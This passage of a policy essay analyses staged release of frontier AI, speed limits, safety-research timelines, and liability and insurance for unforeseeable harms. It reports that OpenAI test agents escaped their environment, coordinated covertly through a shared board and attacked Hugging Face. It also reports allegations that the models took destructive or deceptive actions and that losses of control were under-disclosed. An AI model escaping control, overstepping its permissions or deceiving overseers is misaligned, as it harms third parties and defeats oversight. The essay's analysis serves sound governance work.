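where κ is the number of users who would be enough to make it certain and α, which is less than 1, measures how quickly small trials become informative. If α is one half, a trial with 1 per cent of κ has a 10 per cent chance of teaching something, and one with 25 per cent has a 50 per cent chance. The best trial then grows with the square of the ratio between what the information is worth later and what each extra user's exposure costs now. An optimistic developer who thinks this ratio is twice as high as the regulator does will want a trial four times as large.

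That disagreement is why they prefer a limit on users over a tax on harm. A developer who is sure its model is safe expects to pay almost no tax, so the tax hardly changes the developer's behavior. A regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but then they would pretend to be worried.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about risks to society, in a programme called Project Glasswing. When the paper first circulated, many readers thought it implausible that a company would do this. This one case shows that a restricted release of a frontier model is commercially possible, but not that companies will usually choose trials of the right size.

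### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

A period without incidents can also mislead. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a hidden danger, which would have a 5 per cent chance of causing an incident each month. After seven months without an incident, the chance that the danger exists has fallen below 15 per cent. A developer that tolerates a 15 per cent chance will then expand, but a public that tolerates only 5 per cent would want it to wait until 31 months had passed without an incident. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this pattern weak optimism. The developer grows more confident, but not enough for the public to think continuing is justified. They show that without firm limits, this kind of learning can leave society worse off than no learning, because it leads the developer to continue.

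Their remedy is to let a company expand freely up to a limit, which the regulator raises or lowers as it learns. A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds the possibility of learning by waiting. The limit then becomes a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period.

The argument for a speed limit is that it protects the public even though the regulator does not know what a company has learned privately or how much risk it is willing to take. In the worst case the company knows nothing extra, and no policy can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen itself. A speed limit along that path guarantees at least this result. The company cannot go faster, and if it goes more slowly, something it knows has made it cautious, and a public less willing to take risks would want it to be cautious too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon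 the limit later, so the policy does not depend on anyone believing a promise.

To set the limit, however, the regulator has to know its own best path, which requires a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. It has neither for unforeseeable harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that planning for the worst case is often a good guide to policy, but they defend it for dangerous technologies. A rough speed limit still has one advantage over a rule about particular harms, because it restricts how far any harm, including one nobody has listed, can spread before people notice.

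### How much safety a year can buy

Waiting has a second purpose, which is to give researchers time to make the next model safer. As in Bostrom's delay model, the value of the time depends on how fast they work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator that wants to promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the chance of it per month is roughly

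[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is the ability of the best model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the state hazard, the danger that builds up the longer a system is in use. The second term contains k, the step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down spreads the same total step hazard over more months and adds to the state hazard, so a steadily slower pace makes people safer only if S grows enough to make up for it.

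In the main scenario, the ceiling is 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that, and researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times (ln 57/ln 2) to reach the ceiling. If all the computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, for a limit of 30 months, so the promise looks possible to keep. But if safety research were half as productive, it would need more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one promise or the other. No policy could work if productivity were below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the figure in the scenario.

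Development needs computing power too, so the true requirement is higher. Gan's workable plan is to put all computing power into safety research for a year and then repeat the original path of development. Because computing power quadruples in that year, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes, a threshold Gan calls the plan's productivity bound. At that threshold, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. However, customers get no service for 30 months, which loses 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a plan with 7.5 months of initial research loses only 4.1 per cent of that value and also leaves a risk of about 8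 per cent.

The main inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of permissible delay all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So does the estimate that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40 per cent. Gan derived the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, by treating that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. Lower figures do not change the 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan's ceiling falls along with the danger, but they reduce the plan's benefit.

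The scenario is more useful for showing how pace affects risk than for its exact percentages. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches development from 18 to 30 months raises the risk by about 5 points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 points even without useful research, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. Catching up that quickly could create other dangers, though. If half of what researchers learn from today's models no longer applies to the strongest ones, the plan to pause first needs research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. This is a real possibility, because a stronger model may fail in ways that today's models do not.

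A monthly ceiling also offers less protection than it appears to. A hazard of 4.9 per cent a month for 30 months would result in a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 8 per cent figure is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Stages and stopping conditions

A developer that chooses a staged release has to decide how long each stage lasts, what would halt the release and how to reverse it. The length of each stage should depend on how slowly harms are likely to appear. A month is long enough to discover that a model deletes customers' files, but too short to discover that junior staff who rely on it never learn their jobs. Doubling access every month would be too fast to catch harms that take six months to appear.

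Stopping conditions work best when the developer writes them down before the stage begins, because after several quiet months everyone involved will be more confident and customers will be asking for access. The developer could stop after a single serious failure that staff cannot explain, or if more than 5 per cent of logged failures are of a kind seen only once. The second condition would have been met in the earlier example, where the figure was 6 per cent. A written rule might also have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, if it had barred OpenAI from restarting its paused tests until staff had shown that the agents could no longer communicate.

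Incident reports have to come from outside a company's customer base too, because its AI can affect people and organizations that don't use it. Hugging Face, for example, was not taking part in the OpenAI test that affected it. Companies also need to pool these reports, which some laws now partly require. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 and five companies each have 100,000 users, each company will see about one case and may dismiss it as chance, but someone who sees all five is more likely to investigate.

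Finally, the developer has to be able to withdraw the model at every stage. To make this possible, the developer can keep the previous model running, not offer the new one for download, and ask hospitals and other critical users to show that they could manage without it. It can also switch a random group of customers back to the old model for a few weeks. This tests whether withdrawal works and provides a comparison group, which makes slow harms easier to spot.

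### The Utah prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah uses such stages. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the state lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

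The stages suit the harm the state is most likely to worry about. An unsuitable cream usually irritates the skin within days or weeks, the patient notices, and stopping the treatment mostly solves the problem. The stages also include enough patients to reveal common errors. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error suggest a rate below 3 per cent, and 500 suggest one below 0.6 per cent. The first stage is the most uncertain, but it is also the safest because the physician sees those 100 prescriptions before the patients do.

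The same design would be poor at catching rare or slow harms. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of occurring among the first 500. If the list includes antibiotic creams, careless prescribing could make bacteria more resistant, which might take years to show and would affect people who never used the system. With a frontier model, the 501st user may also ask for something entirely different from what the first 500 wanted. The number of users is then a poor measure of experience, so a developer would do better to allow one type of use at a time.

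### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies were calling for limits on their own speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) supported such limits because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because more capable agents could cause a catastrophe if they behaved as OpenAI's did in July. Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and a pace, and that governments seek a worldwide agreement.

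Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also made a small commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable.

Critics found this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car approaching the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level, in which case six waits would add 12 weeks. In Gan's scenario, even if a company spent each fortnight entirely on safety research, one wait would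 reduce the later danger by about 10 per cent, and all six by a little under half.

Two weeks are more useful, however, for observing a new model. In July, five days passed between the first message on the agents' shared board and the end of the attack. If a company watched a new model closely for 14 days before the model had any part in building its successor, it could catch trouble that develops that quickly, but it would miss trouble that develops more slowly.

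OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, so the pace would depend on evidence rather than a schedule. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

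Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. These are serious objections. Developers can already predict a model's loss far better than its abilities, so a limit on perplexity would restrict the most predictable part of progress. Training on rewards can also encourage cheating, so companies could respond to the limit by doing more of the training that has produced some of the worst surprises. The principle of showing adequate safeguards before each step could still be applied with a better measure. But it would cover unforeseeable harms only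 if "adequate" included the ability to stop and go back, because nobody can demonstrate a safeguard against a danger they have not described.

### If the answers come too late

All these plans depend on the extra time producing answers. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in TIME in October 2026 that the key questions will not be settled in time. If he is right, waiting loses much, but perhaps not all, of its option value. In the two-year example with a permanent release, suppose a year of research has a chance λ of exposing the danger if it exists. Waiting is then worth 1 + 6λ, compared with 2 for releasing now, so waiting is better whenever λ is above one in six, even if the research will probably fail.

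If λ is close to zero, the decision depends on the initial estimate of danger. With a 30 per cent chance of danger, releasing now is better than waiting, but with a 40 per cent chance, release loses 2 units a year on average and the developer should not release at all. Irving's view therefore favours neither speed nor delay without a judgement about the danger. It does count against any plan that describes a short wait as enough to make a very dangerous system safe.

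Rivals may not wait either. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei fears authoritarian states would build the technology first. Lifland and Amodei agree that one country can slow down for only a limited time before rivals catch up, and differ mainly on whether that time is enough.

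This constraint applies much less to releases than to development. A company can give a finished model to customers in stages while continuing its research, so it can release slowly without losing its technical lead, although it does lose revenue. Because the research continues, a slow release provides no protection from what happens inside the company. For example, a limit on customer numbers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers also need stages for internal use, starting with a few closely watched agents that have no internet access and adding more only after seeing what the first ones do.

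## Assigning legal responsibility for harms nobody foresaw

Even a careful staged release can hurt someone, and a court may then have to decide who pays. The decision often depends on whether the harm was legally foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, whether or not the defendant did. Developers know beforehand that a court may have to decide this, so the rule that courts apply also affects how hard developers look for danger.

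### The kind of harm and the way it happens

Most claims for accidental harm are negligence claims. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The exact way the harm came about need not be foreseeable. In the leading British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. The defence argued that nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns were a foreseeable result of a child playing with a paraffin lamp.

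By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents attack another company could not escape liability by showing that nobody expected them to organise through folder names. But liability depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. A cyberattack by AI agents was foreseeable in 2026, while an attack by hundreds of agents trying to learn how a test was scored probably was not. A wholly new kind of harm, such as damage to the ozone layer in the 1930s, falls outside negligence under any reasonable description.

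What counts as foreseeable also changes as people learn. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that the invented court cases in some AI-written legal briefs are a calculable result of how the models work. A lawyer who files such a brief today can't call the invented cases unforeseeable, though the first lawyer to file one had better grounds for saying so.

Companies can make harms foreseeable by warning about them. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), courts may treat developers' public warnings and voluntary safety standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Four campaign groups are already using such warnings against five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei and Musk on the danger of catastrophe. A general warning that AI might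 end the world does not make every particular harm foreseeable. Still, a company that studies dangers and publishes the results gives future opponents evidence they would not get from a company that never looked.

### The Learned Hand test

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was on board. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

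B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction.

Suppose better isolation of test agents would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a break-in at another company from 3 to 0.5 per cent. If a break-in would cost the victims $200 million, the isolation prevents an expected loss of 0.025 × $200 million = $5 million. That is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. But if nobody could have thought of a break-in, there is no probability or loss to weigh against the cost, and the calculation sets no level of care. The developer might have needed the isolation for another reason, such as stopping thieves from copying the model. Even if leaving it out was negligent for that reason, someone who suffers a quite different kind of harm usually can't recover damages.

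AI's benefits enter the formula through B, because the burden of a delay includes what users lose by it. Suppose waiting a year would cost users $48 billion in lost benefits and cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by one percentage point. The delay prevents an expected loss of only $10 billion, so releasing the model without it is not negligent. Now suppose a staged release would cut the chance by 0.8 points and cost users $5 billion. It prevents an expected loss of $8 billion, so an immediate release to everyone is negligent. Both results depend on the marginal benefit, meaning the benefits that the precaution would sacrifice, and not on AI's total value to society. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but lawyers often argue along these lines.

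### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in a different form to defective products. A developer may still go ahead because it expects large benefits, but it can't cite them as a defence against someone it has harmed.

Strict liability does not always extend to unforeseeable harm. In a 1994 English case, the House of Lords rejected a water company's claim against a tannery whose spilled solvent had seeped through the ground and polluted the company's borehole more than a mile away. The company did not have to prove carelessness, but it lost because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen this kind of pollution. Legislators who want developers to pay for unforeseeable harms therefore have to say so explicitly.

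The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. Showing that the company itself didn't know about the defect is not enough.

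The defence also has to hold for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control. If the directive had applied at the time, a developer whose coding exercise made its model broadly misaligned might have used this defence before Betley's team published its discovery of this effect. After publication, the developer could hardly have used the defence for a model still running on its own servers, though it might have remained available for a model that people had already downloaded.

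The usual reason for such a defence is that companies might otherwise hold back useful products. The law thus gives people less protection against unforeseeable harm for the sake of innovation's expected benefits, and the first victims of an undiscoverable defect bear the loss. EU countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of products if the public interest justifies it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a business in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

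American law on AI products is less settled. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* cites a New York trial court decision that let claims about an algorithm's design proceed against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida has pleaded both negligence and strict liability in its ChatGPT case.

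*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further and makes a case for strict-liability criminal offences, comparing agents that escape a developer's control to chemicals that leak into waterways. The comparison works for known dangers, because a chemical company knows what it has to contain. But punishing people for harm nobody could have foreseen is harder to justify than making a company pay for it.

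### Foreseeability in the new AI laws

Recent laws on AI add duties that apply before anyone sues. Most of these duties depend on foreseeability too.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Harms covered | Can benefits offset risk? | Reports after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Foreseeable and material" catastrophic risks | No rule; developers set their own risk limits | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
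| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, after amendments | No rule; developers set their own risk limits | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks | No explicit rule; remaining risks of high-risk systems must be acceptable | Serious incidents, without undue delay for the most capable models |
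| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | Defects that someone could have discovered | No explicit rule | None |

California's law covers foreseeable risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Under this definition, a developer therefore has no duty to plan for a disaster of an unknown kind or one made up of many small incidents.

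The law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so disputes can depend on what a company promised. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

Fry explains that providers of high-risk systems in Europe have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. They must also repeat the official assessment if a system changes substantially after going on sale. The second duty is more useful against unforeseen harms because it does not require anyone to predict what the change will do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

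Benefits mattered more when legislators decided what to regulate. As Fry notes, supporters of the European approach say that leaving low-risk systems alone preserves their economic benefits. Companies that set their own risk limits can also take benefits into account.

Reporting rules can cover harms nobody predicted, since a company only has to recognise an incident after it happens. But the lists of reportable incidents are limited too. California's list mostly requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and KQED reported that it fell outside the state's AI law. KQED also reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident is of little use if the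 developer isn't checking for incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. The state alleges that OpenAI nevertheless removed safeguards for its experiments, used a test environment that agents could get out of, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. These allegations don't depend on OpenAI having predicted the agents' message board or their motive. Bonta's argument resembles the reasoning in the Edinburgh case, where the kind of injury had to be foreseeable but the explosion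 did not.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first public response, in which its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. He did not argue that the attack was unforeseeable, which would be hard to maintain if every lab has identified the problem. His objection is more useful to OpenAI on the question of care, because a court may want to know whether other developers did any better.

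Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, so the state doesn't have to prove that Hugging Face's particular losses were foreseeable. It has to show, for example, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards or unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares. Foreseeability still matters, because the accusation that OpenAI knowingly endangered people depends on what the company knew.

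Benefits may also matter, because California courts can weigh the harm from an alleged nuisance against the social usefulness of the activity. OpenAI could argue that testing models' hacking skills helps make the models safe. Bonta accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and better defences against cyberattacks, but only if companies develop it safely. The state also objects that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. This objection is a strong reply to an argument from total benefits because it concerns who bears the cost.

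The financial penalties could be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. They would owe far more if it counted a violation for every user OpenAI allegedly misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which could cost much more.

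### Whether liability makes developers search

The main argument for making developers pay for unforeseeable harms is that it would give them a reason to look for hidden dangers. Suppose $20 million of open-ended testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding and removing a danger that would otherwise cause $500 million of harm. The testing prevents $50 million of harm on average, so a developer that must pay for all harm gains an average of $30 million by testing. If the developer must pay only for foreseeable harm, it spends $20 million on testing and saves nothing, because this danger is unforeseeable.

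A state-of-knowledge defence gives developers a reason to use existing testing methods, because they would be liable for defects those methods could have found. They have much less reason to invent a better test, which might reveal a defect for which they would never have been liable. This is a serious weakness because the field's methods are still at an early stage.

Some precautions, such as isolating agents and limiting the number of users, work against unidentified dangers, so liability for unforeseen harms could do more than move the loss from the victim to the developer. Sceptics overlook these precautions when they object that nobody can guard against a harm that nobody can describe. Moving the loss also has some value in itself, since the developer chose the risk and collects the profit.

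A better objection is that developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model provides $100 billion of benefit to society and causes an expected $30 billion of harm, and the developer keeps $20 billion of the benefit. Society gains $70 billion from the release, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm loses $10 billion and won't release the model. This is a good reason to limit liability or subsidise some uses, particularly in medicine, though it depends on knowing that the benefits are larger than the harm.

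*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a system of private oversight from civil claims over harm caused by users' misuse of their models. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use, so the proposal would probably not protect a company whose test agents attacked someone else. But it would weaken developers' incentive to look for unexpected misuse, which is one of the main sources of unforeseen harm.

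### Harms too large to pay for

Liability also fails when nobody is left to sue, or when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, which is the most its shareholders can lose. If a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion to cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the precaution would save the public $100 billion on average but save the developer only $10 billion, which is less than it costs.

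The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation. The extra payment would cover the catastrophic risk that the developer had taken:

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × loss) / chance of a small accident

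Suppose a release has a one in 100,000 chance of killing all Americans, a loss of $3,400 trillion at the value of a life used earlier. The expected loss is $34 billion. If the same weakness has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident first, the punitive damages for that accident are $340 billion. When the developer decides whether to release the model, it therefore expects to pay damages equal to the full $34 billion. It can still be sued after the small accident because the catastrophe has not happened.

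This is an ingenious answer to the problem of bankruptcy, but it requires estimating the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can do for an unforeseeable harm. It also works only if the danger causes small accidents first and the company can afford the penalty. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the small accident caused $10 million of damage, the award would rarely exceed $90 million, a tiny fraction of what the formula requires.

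### Insurance and its exclusions

Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims get paid, and insurers have their own reasons to inspect a developer's precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) favours strict, capped liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents, with only the developer liable so that victims know whom to sue. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear power.

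Insurers, however, are seeking to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of these requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained the option to exclude such claims but said it had no current plans to do so.

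The insurers have understandable reasons. They can't observe how customers use AI. Insurance also works by pooling losses that mostly happen independently, like house fires, whereas one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Underwriters could estimate some of these losses from detailed scenarios, but they would still be guessing about harms that no scenario describes.

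Developers' own insurance cover is also small. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, which is 0.03 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

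Contracts pass much of the remaining risk to customers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Under that limit, a business that pays $120,000 a year and loses $5 million through an unforeseen fault would recover at most $120,000. Such a contract does not bind those who never signed it, such as Hugging Face.

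A law that required full insurance against catastrophe would amount to a ban, because nobody sells that much cover. Governments have solved this problem before by taking on part of the risk. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a federal backstop for nuclear accidents after private insurers refused to cover them on terms that power companies could afford. CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for the largest AI losses. But AI models run in thousands of businesses at once, while the nuclear law, as CSIS notes, covers only about a hundred reactors in known places under a single regulator.

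A public backstop also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, because taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes while the developer keeps the profit. Legislators who adopt one are in effect deciding that AI's benefits justify making the public carry that risk. In return, they could ask for inspections or limits on the size of a release.

### Liability compared with rules made in advance

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) compares liability with taxes and bans in a model of two competing technologies. Suppose each technology is worth 10 units in its first version and 20 in an improved one, and one technology is known to cause 15 units of harm in either version. Banning that technology prevents the harm but also loses the net gain of 5 from its improved version. A tax of 15 is better because it keeps the first version off the market but allows the improved one.

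The second technology has, say, a 30 per cent chance of causing the same harm. If the government taxes only proven harm, its adopters ignore an expected loss of 4.5 units. Liability makes them take that loss into account before anyone knows whether the danger is real. In Gans's model, liability always does at least as well as the tax, and the tax at least as well as a ban on use.

Limited assets weaken this result. If adopters of the second technology's first version can pay no more than the 10 units it is worth, they factor in an expected loss of 3 units instead of 4.5. Gans also admits that assuming enforceable liability is fairly optimistic, and that the case for a ban grows stronger when the harm exceeds the benefits of even the improved version. Everyone in the model knows how large the harm would be, so the result applies to uncertain harms that people can describe. It supports liability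 for moderate harms from AI but gives little reason to rely on liability for catastrophes.

When nobody could pay for a harm, regulators have to act before it happens, and American law makes that difficult. Wansley explains in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, answer objections, show that the rule's benefits justify its costs and defend it in court. With a new technology, they often lack the evidence to do this, so they wait. By the time they have it, the industry may be powerful enough to block the rule. The procedure also favours detailed forecasts of AI's benefits, because an agency must count lost benefits as a cost of regulation but can't put a figure on harms that nobody has described.

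Wansley would let agencies temporarily restrict a risky technology while they run experiments on it, and then require them either to make a permanent rule or to lift the restriction. An agency could use this power to limit a new model to trial users before anyone had identified a particular harm. But Wansley accepts that experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, and too slow for dangers that stay hidden for decades. In those cases the agency would have to decide on the restriction without experimental evidence.
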